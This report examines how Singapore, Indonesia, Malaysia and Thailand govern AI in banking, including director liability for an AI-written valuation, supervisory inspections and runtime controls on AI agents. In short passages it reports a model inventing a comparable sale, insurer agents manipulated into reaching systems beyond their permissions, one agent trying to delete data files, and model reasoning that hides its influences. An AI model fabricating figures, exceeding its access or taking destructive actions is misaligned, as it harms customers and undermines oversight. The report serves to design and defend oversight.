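Suppose a Singapore-listed food distributor wants to buy a cold-storage company that earns S$6 million a year. Hui Min, the finance chief, has a language model write the valuation. It multiplies the S$6 million by the average ratio of price to earnings in three recent sales of similar companies, which are 7, 8 and 15:

(7 + 8 + 15) ÷ 3 × S$6 million = S$60 million

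The third sale never happened. Without it, the average is 7.5 and the value is S$45 million. The board pays S$58 million. Two years later, new owners discover the mistake and have the company sue the former directors for S$13 million.

The judge would first ask whom the directors relied on. If they reasonably thought Hui Min competent, section 157C could protect them. The section would be much harder to use if one of the directors had produced the valuation with a chatbot and passed it round.

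The directors' position also depends on whether anything in the paper should have made them ask for more. A ratio of 15 beside 7 and 8 stands out, especially if the paper gives no source for it. In Goh's case, the company argued that a form showing a customer debt of US$132 million should have alarmed him. The appeal judges disagreed, since the customer was large and the form put the debt within the usual 60-day credit period. If the invented ratio had been 8.5, the directors here would have had a similar defence. A director who asked about the 15 would also be in a strong position if Hui Min wrongly told them she had checked it.

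The company would then have to prove that asking would have saved the money. This should be easier than in Goh's case, where the fraud was extensive. An analyst could probably have found within an hour that there was no record of the third sale. But if a rival had offered S$57 million and the board had wanted the warehouses at almost any price, the company might have paid S$58 million anyway.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
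| --- | --- |
| Board paper | Whether the directors could see that AI wrote it, and what sources it gave |
| Prompts, outputs and model version | Whether the tool warned Hui Min that the sales needed checking |
| Emails and working files | Whether anyone looked up the three sales |
| Minutes | Whether a director questioned the ratio of 15, and the reply |
| Rival bids and price limits | Whether the board would have paid less with the right figure |
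| Internal approval rules | Who had authority to agree to the deal |

Approval rules can matter when a company sues an executive. In the Singapore High Court case *Darco Water Technologies Ltd v Thye Kim Meng* (2022), a company sued its former chief executive partly over a US$1 million deposit for a planned acquisition in Vietnam. The group's charter required board approval for certain contracts above S$20 million, but the judge found that this requirement didn't cover the preliminary agreement. She dismissed the whole claim.

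Chat records can be used as evidence against the people who made them. Bell describes a Delaware case in which the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio it had bought. He later deleted the logs, but the other side still used the AI's output against him at trial, and legal privilege didn't protect it. Hui Min's company should keep its prompts, since deleting them would look worse than most of what they contain. It doesn't need an AI transcript of the board meeting, because ordinary minutes can record that a director asked about the 15, and Bell warns that transcripts can discourage frank discussion.

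In Malaysia, the directors could rely on section 214, as those in the IRIS case did, but they would have to show that they had informed themselves and reasonably believed in the price. Under section 215, they would also be expected to assess the valuation independently. In Indonesia, the directors would have to prove their own care, and a large enough deal would have needed an appraiser. Philippine directors would probably escape liability for missing one bad number, but might not if they had gone ahead after someone warned them about it.

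### A bank's directors and everyone else's

If the buyer were a Singapore bank, its directors would owe the same company-law duties and could use the same defences. They would also answer to MAS, which can act before the bank loses money and without proving that a better question would have prevented a loss. An examiner could choose ten AI-written papers on loans to companies, look up the figures, and tell the board to fix its checks even if every borrower was repaying.

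The directors of the food distributor may never face such a check. In Goh, IRIS and Darco, companies sued former directors. A sitting board rarely sues its own members, so if the cold-storage business does well, the invented sale may go unnoticed in the files.

A bank's own procedures can help or hurt its directors in court. If its AI inventory shows that validators tested the valuation tool and staff checked its sources, the directors have good evidence of care. If the validators had warned that the tool invents sales and the board approved the deal anyway, the company's lawyers would start with that warning. They could also cite the MAS Guidelines to argue what a careful bank director does, although a judge wouldn't have to treat them as the legal standard. The distributor's former directors would have no comparable text, so the two sides would argue over what a reasonable director ought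 to know about AI, and their experts could easily disagree.

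## How supervisors check, and what they have found

Supervisors learn most of what they know about a bank's AI from the bank. The bank's staff fill in questionnaires, hand over model documents and answer examiners' questions, and the supervisor chooses which answers to test.

### Ways to look inside a bank

| Tool | Example in the region | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry survey | BNM's 2024 survey of banks and insurers | Little evidence on the quality of controls |
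| Thematic review (one subject at several firms) | MAS's 2024 review of AI at selected banks | Covers few firms |
| On-site inspection | Regular bank examinations in all four countries | Expensive, with mostly confidential findings |
| Self-assessment | OJK's digital maturity assessment | The bank marks its own work |
| Sandbox (a supervised trial with limited customers) | The BOT's trials of face recognition for opening accounts | Few customers and a short trial |
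| Joint handbook | Singapore's Project MindForge toolkit | The firms it advises helped write it |

Only an inspection lets the supervisor compare a bank's claims with its files. Suppose a bank lists 100 models and says it has validated them all, but ten have no validation report. An examiner who asks for the reports on 20 randomly chosen models has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only two reports are missing, the chance falls to about 36%, so a sample of this size can easily miss isolated lapses.

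OJK has used its sandbox to test alternative credit scores, which are built from data such as phone bills, and in 2024 it issued a regulation to license the firms that sell them. The trials let OJK examine the scores before they were used on most borrowers, but a trial rarely lasts long enough to show whether the scores predict defaults.

The MindForge handbook sets out 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm expects the handbook and the draft Guidelines to make MAS more likely to cover AI in routine inspections and thematic reviews.

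### MAS's 2024 review of banks

MAS reviewed AI at selected banks in mid-2024 and published its findings that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. It didn't name the banks or say how many it reviewed, and it described its method only briefly. It attributed findings to "most banks", "a few banks" or "one bank". MAS aimed to collect good practices to share with the industry, so the paper is more useful as a catalogue of what large banks can do than as an audit.

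MAS can be more critical in public. Its *Information Paper on Complaints Management Practices* (2026) draws on inspections of selected banks and insurers, and covers both sound practices and areas the firms should strengthen.

In its AI review, MAS found that banks used predictive models heavily in three areas. In risk management, the models detected fraud, money laundering and abnormal market movements, and estimated how many borrowers would repay early. In customer service, they predicted preferences and chose which products to recommend. Internal uses included checking customer information, sorting IT incidents by urgency and forecasting ATM withdrawals. Generative AI was at an early stage. Banks mostly gave it to staff for work such as coding and summarising documents, with a person checking the output, and generally did not use it in services for customers.

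The most useful practices concern the choice of model. Most banks made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and some also made them build the simpler model and show how much accuracy the complex one added. Aisyah's bank would need this comparison before replacing a readable credit score with an opaque one.

Banks also approved each model for a specific place and purpose. A model approved for Singapore wasn't automatically approved for Malaysia, because the customers and data might differ. One bank linked its list of AI uses to its records on data, technology and controls, so staff could see which other systems each model depended on.

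Some banks let certain models, such as those that detect fraud, update themselves because criminals change tactics quickly. These banks had to justify the automation and limit what could change. A model might retrain on newer data, for example, but its basic design had to stay the same. The banks also checked incoming data more closely and set stricter alerts for falling performance.

Most banks piloted generative AI for a limited time and with a limited number of users. The more advanced banks built test sets from their own material. A model that summarises news articles well may do badly on customer complaints, which contain the bank's product names and probably weren't in its training data.

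MAS described few weaknesses, though some of the practices it listed look weak:

- A small number of banks still kept their AI inventory in spreadsheets, which MAS said were more likely to go out of date.
- Most banks required independent validation only for higher-risk AI. Other systems got a peer review, often from another team with the same reporting line as the developers. One bank had independent validators check everything.
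- Some banks set a minimum level of explanation for each kind of use. Others let a system's users and owners decide how much was enough and justify their choice.
- Suppliers didn't always tell banks about changes they considered immaterial.

The second practice is risky when a bank rates a system's risk too low. Suppose the lending team gives a low risk rating to the tool that reads bank statements, because the tool makes no decisions. Colleagues under the same manager then review it, and nobody outside the department finds out that it sometimes adds an extra zero to an amount.

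MAS published no results for any of these controls, so the paper doesn't show how many models validators rejected, how often monitoring caught a failure, or whether the bank that validated everything had fewer problems than the others.

### From good practice to expectation

MAS built much of its 2025 draft Guidelines on what it had seen.

| Practice in 2024 | Banks that had it | Draft Guidelines of 2025 | ASIFMA's reply |
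| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking AI by impact, complexity and reliance | Most | The same three criteria | Complexity should be secondary |
| AI inventory | Most | Expected, accurate and up to date | Shorter entries for low-risk uses |
| Forum drawn from several departments | A number | Dedicated committee if overall AI risk is material | Existing committees are enough |
| Kill switch, which turns a system off at once | A few, for critical uses | Included in the technology controls | Not feasible for some systems |
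| Extra tests where a supplier discloses too little | Still being explored | Expected | Define "inadequate" disclosure |

The practice in the last row changed fastest. Banks were exploring these tests in December 2024, and eleven months later MAS proposed to expect them. Kill switches, which a few banks had adopted, also appeared in a draft for the whole sector. ASIFMA asked when a less drastic control would be enough, such as limiting how many requests a system handles or sending its work to a fallback.

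Because MAS draws on what banks already do, it is hard for a bank to argue that a control is impossible when its competitors use it. But the evidence came from selected banks, and the Guidelines apply to every financial institution. MAS had already written in 2024 that the practices should generally apply to other firms too. A large bank can give its validators their own reporting line, but a payment firm with 30 staff may have only two people who understand its fraud model. Those two probably built the model, so they could not validate it independently.

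The subjects of the review carried over into the final text. Xinhua lists oversight, control of AI through its life cycle and supplier risk among the key expectations, and the 2024 paper has a part on each. The press accounts don't make clear whether MAS kept the draft's wording on kill switches or extra tests.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand

OJK relies more on what banks report about themselves. Under POJK 11/2022, commercial banks assess their own digital maturity every year, and an OJK circular from 2023 sets out the method. The assessment covers how well a bank develops and manages its technology, including its data and risk management. It wasn't designed to test individual AI models, so a bank could score well while using a model that refuses too many self-employed borrowers.

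The scores still help OJK decide which banks to inspect. If two similar banks give themselves the same high score, but one receives three times as many complaints about its app, OJK has a good reason to inspect that one first. It can also compare each bank's score with its later incidents, because banks must notify OJK of a serious technology incident within 24 hours of learning about it.

Bank Negara Malaysia's interviews and survey covered far more firms than the Monetary Authority of Singapore's review. They showed where firms used AI and what worried them about it, but not whether the firms' controls worked.

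Thai banks assess their own cyber resilience under a BOT framework, and BOT examiners inspect their technology. Both checks matter for AI, since a fraud model is unreliable if attackers can change its data. But the BOT's AI guidelines were 15 months old in December 2026, which is little time for a full round of inspections.

MAS's paper is probably the most detailed public account of AI controls at banks in Southeast Asia. But supervisors normally keep inspection findings confidential, so OJK, BNM and the BOT may know much more about their banks' AI than they have published.

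### Penalties and incidents

Southeast Asian regulators have published few, if any, penalties against banks for faulty AI models. The best-known recent cases in Singapore concern outages and money laundering.

After several failures of DBS's digital services, MAS made the bank hold extra capital, which reached about S$1.6 billion in May 2023. That November, after a cooling failure at a data centre caused an outage, MAS barred DBS from non-essential technology changes for six months. MAS could use both measures against a bank whose AI kept failing, and a six-month freeze would probably hurt a bank with hundreds of AI projects more than a fine would.

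In July 2025, MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million over a S$3 billion money-laundering case. Among other failings, some firms hadn't properly reviewed transactions that their own systems had flagged as suspicious. MAS didn't need AI guidance to act, because its binding rules on money laundering already covered this failure.

A future AI case may look similar. If a faulty model failed to flag criminals, the published notice would probably cite the money-laundering rules. If a chatbot misquoted fees, BNM would cite its policy on fair treatment. Someone who searched enforcement notices for "artificial intelligence" could miss both.

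Reports of attacks on banks' AI are easier to find. In late 2024, the security company Group-IB reported that an Indonesian financial institution had detected more than 1,100 attempts to use AI-generated photographs to get past the identity check in its loan application. The attempts targeted the institution's face-matching software, and their detection suggests that its other checks worked at least partly. Group-IB sells fraud protection, so it benefits when banks worry about such attacks.

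The shortage of penalties suggests that the region hasn't had an AI failure as visible as the DBS outages, which customers noticed within minutes. It is much weaker evidence about less noticeable failures. If a credit model refuses 5% too many stall owners, each applicant sees only one refusal and may never learn that a model was involved, so regulators may receive no complaints to follow up.

Clean inspections are also weaker evidence than they seem. If examiners checked ten randomly chosen banks and found no serious AI problem, up to about a quarter of all banks could still have one, at 95% confidence. When supervisors do find a problem, they normally have the bank fix it privately.

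### Principles or detailed rules

The first argument for principles is that they outlast the technology. MAS wrote FEAT four years before ChatGPT, and its principle that customers can ask for a review works just as well when a language model has read their bank statements. Detailed text goes out of date faster. For example, ASIFMA objected that the draft Guidelines referred to particular kinds of processor, which could date quickly, and suggested asking for "resilient and scalable" infrastructure instead.

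FEAT also shows the limits of this argument, since principles last longer than rules partly because they leave more out. If a supplier's model changes overnight, the bank is accountable under FEAT, but the principles don't suggest what it should have done beforehand. MAS needed the longer Guidelines for that, and Tan reports that MAS will consult on AI agents just a year after issuing them.

The second argument is that one text can suit firms of different sizes. MAS's review supports this, at least for banks. If MAS had required independent validation of all AI in 2024, only one of the reviewed banks would clearly have complied, and the others would have needed independent validators for tools that sort IT incidents.

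The first argument against leaving firms to interpret a broad standard is cost. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that a detailed rule costs more to write, because the regulator has to settle its content in advance, while a broad standard costs more to use, because everyone who applies it has to work out what it means. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that come up often. If 1,000 small firms each spent S$20,000 on advice about how to rank AI, they would spend S$20 million in total, and MAS could write a standard form for far less.

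The industry's letters partly support this. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters describes the draft as less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but expects it to require "major compliance uplift exercises". ASIFMA praised the principles-based approach, then asked MAS to clarify more than a dozen points, including what counts as a protected attribute in Singapore and which tests a firm must finish before a pilot. It also requested checklists, and templates for smaller firms.

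ASIFMA is being consistent, because firms want freedom to keep the methods they already have and clear answers on matters where they have none. Its members were split over a template for the inventory because some feared that examiners would start to treat an optional form as compulsory.

The "strong support" for principles that MAS reported may partly reflect who responded. ASIFMA has about 150 member firms, most of which have compliance departments. The Investment Company Institute also favoured principles, but it found the draft too "prescriptive" and preferred the existing rules plus voluntary handbooks. Small payment firms, which might gain the most from a two-page list of things to do, are less likely to write to MAS.

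Principles are also hard to verify and need more supervision than rules do. Two examiners can disagree about whether a bank's human oversight is "appropriate", but not about whether the bank has an inventory. Before 2008 the United Kingdom's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted principles-based regulation, and in 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA's internal audit of its work on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that failed in 2007, found too few supervisory resources and poor records of what supervisors had done.

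Box-ticking is the weakest objection, because rules encourage it at least as much. A rule that a person must approve every loan refusal would be easy to check, but a clerk could satisfy it by spending eight seconds on each file. ASIFMA similarly argued that documentation for low-risk AI doesn't necessarily improve a firm's assessment.

The evidence favours a mixture of detailed rules and principles. Detailed rules suit yes-or-no questions that come up at every firm, such as whether a bank keeps an inventory, reports serious incidents and records who approved a model. Principles work better for deciding whether a particular model is fair enough to use, because the answer depends on the model. MAS already divides technology risk this way. Its binding notice sets the one-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while its longer guidelines describe good management. For AI, it has so far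 relied almost entirely on guidance.

### What supervisors can do themselves

Judging whether a bank's choices are reasonable takes more skill than working through a checklist. An examiner has to know that a 99% score in a validation report is suspicious, or that a fairness test is meaningless if the bank left out the applicants it refused. People with that knowledge can usually earn more at a bank than at a regulator.

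MAS has concentrated some of its AI expertise in one office. ASIFMA addressed its letter to the head of MAS's Financial Infrastructure & Artificial Intelligence Office, which suggests that specialists handled the consultation. An examiner on a routine visit to an insurer may have no AI background. Smaller regulators have to choose between sending a few specialists to many firms and giving all examiners basic training.

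Regulators also have too many firms to inspect. A regulator that licensed 1,200 firms and examined the AI at 30 of them each year would need 40 years to cover them all. Regulators therefore have to choose firms by risk, which requires data that most are only beginning to collect. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance, and it pointed to gaps in their data and a lack of common definitions.

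Supervisors can test a model without having a copy of it. An examiner could give the bank 200 invented loan applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's occupation, and ask it to explain any large gap in the results. The test works only if the bank runs the applications through the system it uses for real customers, so the examiner should watch the bank run them.

Supervisors use AI too. MAS built a system called Apollo that estimates how likely an expert is to judge a pattern of share trades manipulative, which helps investigators decide which cases to take first. The BOT has experimented with software that analyses the minutes of banks' board meetings. In the Philippines, the BSP uses a chatbot to take complaints from bank customers, so they can report problems without visiting an office.

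These tools could help with the shortage of examiners. Software could compare hundreds of AI inventories and pick out a bank that reports 40 models when its peers report 400. But an examiner who opens only the files the software flags is in much the same position as the clerk who sees the red flag before the deposits. If the software learned from past inspections, it may also send examiners back to the kinds of firm they already inspect. A regulator can guard against this by choosing some inspections at random and comparing the results with the software's predictions.

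## AI agents that act inside a bank

If a bank lets an AI agent pay invoices or approve loans by itself, nobody may look at a decision until a customer complains about it. Even a clerk who approves loan refusals in eight seconds opens every file. The frameworks in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand mostly suit models that give an answer for someone else to use, and they fit agents poorly in several respects.

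### What an agent changes

Validators can test a credit model by comparing its scores with what borrowers later did, because each applicant gets one score. An agent that prepares a loan file might read a bank statement, order a credit report, email the applicant and fill in a form. In its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) points out that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards its goal and make a mistake in any of them. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it completes 200 steps without a mistake is:

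0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Most mistakes won't matter, and agents often correct them. But a correct result doesn't show that the steps were acceptable. An agent could complete Aisyah's file perfectly after viewing the accounts of 40 other customers. The FSB therefore wants firms to judge an agent's actions as well as its result, and says that how to do this is an active area of research.

Agents can also succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. In *τ-bench* (2024), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had language models act as customer service agents for a simulated shop and airline, and repeated each task several times. The best agent then available completed fewer than half the tasks. In the shop, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. Today's models do far better, but repeated testing is still a good idea because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only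 a 66% chance of eight successes in a row.

A bank also can't easily rank an agent's risk before using it. The FSB distinguishes materiality (how important a use is to the bank) from risk (what could cause harm). An agent that tidies customer addresses has low materiality, but it could do serious damage if it has access to the whole customer database. Some of an agent's mistakes may appear only after launch. An agent that has six tools and takes ten steps can use them in about 60 million sequences. Adding a seventh tool raises that to about 280 million, even though the task hasn't changed.

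DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Testing caught these problems before launch, but it can't cover 60 million sequences.

### How SAFR checks an action

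On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial institutions and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The paper proposes a checkpoint at runtime, while the software is operating, between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is aimed at actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

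SAFR is an industry paper, not a regulation or guidance from MAS. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that the paper sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate future ones. A bank can therefore ignore SAFR without falling short of MAS's expectations, but it still has to control its agents by other means.

Suppose a Singapore bank has an agent whose mandate allows it to pay the bank's approved suppliers up to S$10,000 per invoice and S$200,000 a day, provided that each invoice matches a purchase order. The agent is preparing to pay a cleaning contractor S$4,200.

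The agent starts by declaring the payment. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this declaration as a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision. Here the envelope would hold the amount and the contractor's account, the reason (the invoice is due on Friday), and copies of the invoice and purchase order.

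The checkpoint then identifies the agent making the request by comparing the envelope with the bank's registry of agents. It does this before it considers anything else, and it stops any agent that isn't in the registry.

An agent's authority to make a particular payment comes from a *controls repository*, not from its entry in the registry. The repository is a rulebook that the bank can change. Its rules may come from the bank's own policies, regulatory requirements, product terms or a mandate from a user. The S$10,000 limit would be one rule and the list of approved suppliers another.

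Next, a *disposition engine* compares the proposed payment with the rules that apply to it and chooses one of four outcomes. The cases below show how these outcomes might work for the supplier agent.

| Proposed action | Relevant rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a cleaning contractor S$4,200 | Within every limit, and the documents match | Auto-execute: the payment goes ahead |
| Pay a builder S$38,000 | Above S$10,000 | Escalate: a person decides |
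| Pay S$900 to a company that isn't on the list | Approved suppliers only | Deny: nothing happens |
| Change the order of next week's payments | No money moves, but the bank wants to watch | Observe: presumably the action goes ahead and staff can follow it |

A person reviews only the builder's invoice. The reviewer has the envelope and can compare the invoice with the purchase order. The bank also has to decide what happens if no reviewer is available. A supplier can usually wait until morning, so the payment should wait too. The response to a suspected fraud can't wait, because by morning the money will have left the account.

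Every decision at the checkpoint, including a denial, goes into an audit log. The log is append-only, so the software can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and it is built to reveal tampering. If the builder complains in 2028 that the bank paid late, staff can look up when the agent proposed the payment, which rule stopped it and what the bank decided.

An action can pass the checkpoint's rules on false evidence. In the earlier example, software misread Aisyah's monthly takings of RM6,000 as RM60,000. Under a rule requiring monthly takings of at least RM5,000 for each RM50,000 borrowed, a loan of RM300,000 requires RM30,000. An agent that put the misread figure in its envelope would pass, although Aisyah's actual takings are too low. The bank needs another rule, such as one that makes ordinary software add up the deposits again before any loan goes out.

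According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS has reported uses of SAFR in three areas: payments and treasury operations, document reviews in wealth management, and drafting material for client meetings. Only the payments agents move money. The descriptions cover what the agents do but not how often the checkpoint stopped a bad action or let one through, so they are much stronger evidence that firms can build SAFR than that it prevents losses. Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2026) reports that MAS has invited more partners to help shape later versions.

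### What happens to the other 99%

Suppose a bank's agents propose 20,000 actions a day. If a person spent three minutes on each, the checking would take:

20,000 × 3 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours

That is about 143 people working seven hours a day, which would probably cost more than the agents save. If the checkpoint sends 1% of the actions to a person, the work falls to 200 × 3 minutes, or 10 hours, which two people can do.

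No person reviews the other 19,800 actions, so they depend on the bank's rules and on whoever wrote them. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 actions are wrong. If the checkpoint chose its 1% at random, the reviewers would see about one of the 100. If the rules are good, 80 might be among the 200 that go to a person. If the reviewers recognise 70 of those, 30 wrong actions still go ahead each day, including 10 that a person approved and 20 that nobody looked at.

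A bank can look for those 20 by checking a random sample afterwards. Reviewing 100 of the 19,800 automatic actions would take another five hours a day and would turn up a wrong one about one day in ten. Sampling is a slow way to find such rare errors, but it works well when the error rate jumps. If a new version of the underlying model made 5% of the automatic actions wrong, the sample would contain about five of them, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. The bank would discover the problem by that evening, after about 990 wrong actions.

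Whether the bank can undo those 990 matters as much as how quickly it finds them. The FSB warns that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A bank that releases supplier payments in one batch at 5 p.m. can still cancel them at 4 p.m., but an instant payment usually goes through within seconds. It would make sense for a person to check a larger share of irreversible actions, even when the amounts are smaller.

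The bank can also add software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The FSB accepts that monitoring may sometimes need another AI agent, and uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for systems that raise alerts for people to act on. A second language model is a doubtful safeguard on its own, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Ordinary software is better for checks with an exact answer, such as whether an invoice and a purchase order show the same amount.

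The 1% is a choice, and it can easily depend on staffing. A bank that employs two reviewers will be tempted to set its rules so that 200 actions a day reach them. Sending 2% to a person would take only another 10 hours. The bank could try that for a month, count how many extra mistakes the reviewers catch, and decide whether the money was well spent. It should also watch how the reviewers behave. The FSB suggests looking into "rubber-stamping", where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

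### What the frameworks contain on agents

The MAS Guidelines cover agents. Fintech News Singapore reported that the November 2025 draft included generative AI and newer developments such as AI agents, and shortly before the final version, that it would too. The Guidelines apply to agents mostly through general expectations. A bank should list its agents, and the draft's reliance criterion would tend to rank an agent as riskier than a model whose output goes to a loan officer, because the agent has more autonomy. The draft's kill switch matters more for an agent that makes payments than for a tool that summarises circulars.

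MAS evidently doesn't think this is enough, because it plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance for agents. MAS took almost 11 months to turn its last consultation into final Guidelines, and gave firms a year before the first sections applied. If it opened the new consultation in July 2027 and kept the same pace, new guidance would come out around June 2028 and start to apply around June 2029. These dates are only an extrapolation, and MAS may decide that firms don't need more guidance.

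In the meantime, banks can use the handbook from Project MindForge. The project's first phase covered generative AI, and its second added traditional AI and agents, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*. Its members include eight insurers and 12 banks, one of which is Maybank, Malaysia's largest. At least one Malaysian bank has therefore helped write practical advice on agents in Singapore while BNM is still considering replies to its discussion paper.

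A bank would use the handbook to decide who owns an agent and how to test it, and SAFR to stop a particular payment in real time. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a shift from static oversight of models towards controls applied when an autonomous system acts.

The texts from Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand don't appear to set out separate controls for agents, such as written limits on what each may do. OJK and the BOT call for more human involvement as risk rises, and an agent that approves loans would rank near the top for risk. But if that means a person must approve each action, the bank would again need 143 reviewers. Neither regulator has explained how a bank should meet this expectation at that volume.

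BNM offers the least guidance on AI, but its binding document on technology risk may help more with agents than a voluntary AI guide. Its access control standards require banks to give users only the access their work needs and to separate incompatible duties. If BNM treats an agent as a user, a Malaysian bank couldn't let one agent both add a new supplier and pay it. The FSB recommends the same limit on access, known as "least privilege", for agents and any sub-agents they use.

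The FSB's report has the most detailed list of controls for agents. MAS had a large part in it, since one of its deputy managing directors led the FSB's work on AI. The report suggests giving every agent its own identifier, defining prohibited actions, limiting an agent's contact with other systems until the firm is confident that it is safe, and testing how agents behave with each other. For agents that handle money, it suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a set value. It also mentions keeping agents off payment systems altogether, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, which is stricter than SAFR, where a payment within the rules goes ahead automatically.

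The FSB found that some banks already list each agent's tools and guardrails in their inventories. Where a bank reuses one agent in several departments, it may review the agent once and "certify" it for use within set boundaries. This saves work, but the boundaries have to be narrow. For example, certification to read contracts in the legal department shouldn't also allow an agent to read customers' medical claims.

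The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026, eight days after MAS issued its Guidelines. DIGIT reports that the FSB had expanded the report's coverage of agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The report's 12 practices are voluntary and aren't an international standard.

| Text | What it offers on agents | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAS Guidelines | General expectations that cover agents, with a consultation on more guidance in 2027 | Supervisory expectation from October 2027 and October 2028 |
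| MindForge handbook | Practical advice on managing agents and other AI | Industry advice |
| SAFR | A checkpoint before each action | Industry paper |
| OJK guide | General principles, with human involvement rising with risk | Guidance |
| BOT guidelines | General principles, with human involvement rising with risk | Voluntary |
| BNM discussion paper | Asks for views on AI | None, though binding technology rules apply |
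| FSB report | A menu of controls, many of them specific to agents | Voluntary |

### Accountability still works

Existing accountability rules extend to agents fairly easily, because regulators never held the model itself accountable. If an agent wrongly pays a builder S$38,000, the bank is responsible. Within the bank, the senior manager who approved the agent's limits is responsible for them, much as she would be for a new employee's spending limits.

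This depends on someone having written the limits down. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, one of the replies to the FSB, warns that a firm's authority to act can move unnoticed into the model's behaviour. Suppose a bank gives an agent access to its payment system with the instruction "pay suppliers promptly", and the agent pays a disputed invoice. Nobody had decided whether it could pay disputed invoices, so in effect the model's behaviour became the bank's policy. The manager who gave the agent access is still responsible for doing so, but without a written mandate she would struggle to explain to MAS what she had authorised.

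Indonesia's consumer protection regulation requires a firm to pay for the mistakes of its managers, staff and third parties, but an AI agent is none of these. A customer harmed by an agent's mistake would probably have to attribute it to the manager who set the agent's limits or the supplier who sold it. That shouldn't be hard, but a regulator could make it unnecessary by adding a few words about automated systems.

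The FSB suggests adapting human resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful for access rights, since a bank should cancel an agent's passwords when it retires the agent, as it does when someone resigns. It is misleading for discipline. An employee who ignores a limit can lose a bonus or a job, which deters others. A bank can only change or switch off an agent, so any penalty has to fall on a person.

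### Explanation needs added controls

According to the FSB, a global explanation of an AI agent describes its typical behaviour, and a local explanation traces the reasoning, tools and intermediate decisions that led to one result. A bank can give either explanation only if it recorded the agent's steps at the time.

SAFR's log supplies part of a local explanation. It can show that the agent proposed paying the cleaning contractor, which documents it relied on, and which rules allowed the payment. The record of the rules is reliable because ordinary software can apply them the same way every time. The agent's stated reason for proposing the payment is less reliable, because a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave models hints.

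An examiner will usually care most about whether the bank permitted the action and what evidence it was based on, and a good log records both. A refused customer also needs to know how much each piece of evidence counted. If an agent refuses Budi's loan after weighing his statements, his emails and a credit report, the log lists those inputs but not how much each one counted. The bank can avoid this problem, as it can with any language model, by leaving the decision to an ordinary scoring model. For lending, it shouldn't use an agent that makes the judgment itself.

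Budi also has a stronger case under Article 10 of Indonesia's data protection law if an agent refuses his loan by itself, because his bank can no longer reply that a clerk made the decision.

### Testing before launch is no longer enough

In model risk management, a bank ranks, validates and monitors its models, and relies heavily on what it learns before launch. This approach fails for agents if the bank leaves them alone after validation, because an agent meets situations that the validators didn't test and can gain a new tool or a new version of its language model at any time.

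Using several agents together adds a risk that testing each one separately can miss. Ramasamy, in *Response to Consultation*, urged the FSB to give more attention to the points where one agent hands work to another. Suppose one agent correctly reports that a stall owner took in RM72,000 over the year. A second agent, built for monthly figures, treats this as one month's takings and approves a loan twelve times too large. Validators could test each agent separately on 1,000 files and find nothing wrong, so they need to test the whole chain. The agents should also pass on the unit and period with every figure.

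Banks can keep the familiar sequence if they give an agent more authority as it builds a good record. At first, the agent only recommends payments. After 3,000 recommendations without a serious error, the rule of thumb used for summaries gives a true error rate of no more than about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The bank might then let the agent make payments of up to S$500. Even at a 0.1% error rate, 20,000 actions a day could include 20 serious errors, so the first limits should be small. After a major change to the model, the agent should go back to only recommending payments.

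A bank should also rank an agent's risk by everything the agent can reach, not only by its task, and rank it again whenever that access changes. The agent that tidies up addresses would drop from high risk to low if the bank let it access only the address field. Limiting access in this way is often cheaper than testing the agent more thoroughly.

### Existing principles or binding rules

Most of the financial industry thinks that existing principles are enough. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms worldwide, asked the FSB to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and not to turn its examples into prescriptive rules. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has also defended principles as a way for firms to manage risk proportionately while AI evolves.

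Agents strengthen part of this case. A rule written for today's agents could easily be wrong in two years. The most obvious rule, that a person must approve every payment an agent makes, would either stop banks from using agents for routine payments or lead to thousands of eight-second approvals. Agents didn't require a new accountability principle, and banks already know how to give limited authority to junior staff. SAFR also suggests that firms will work on technical controls without an order from their regulator, although the firms that helped write it are probably more careful than most.

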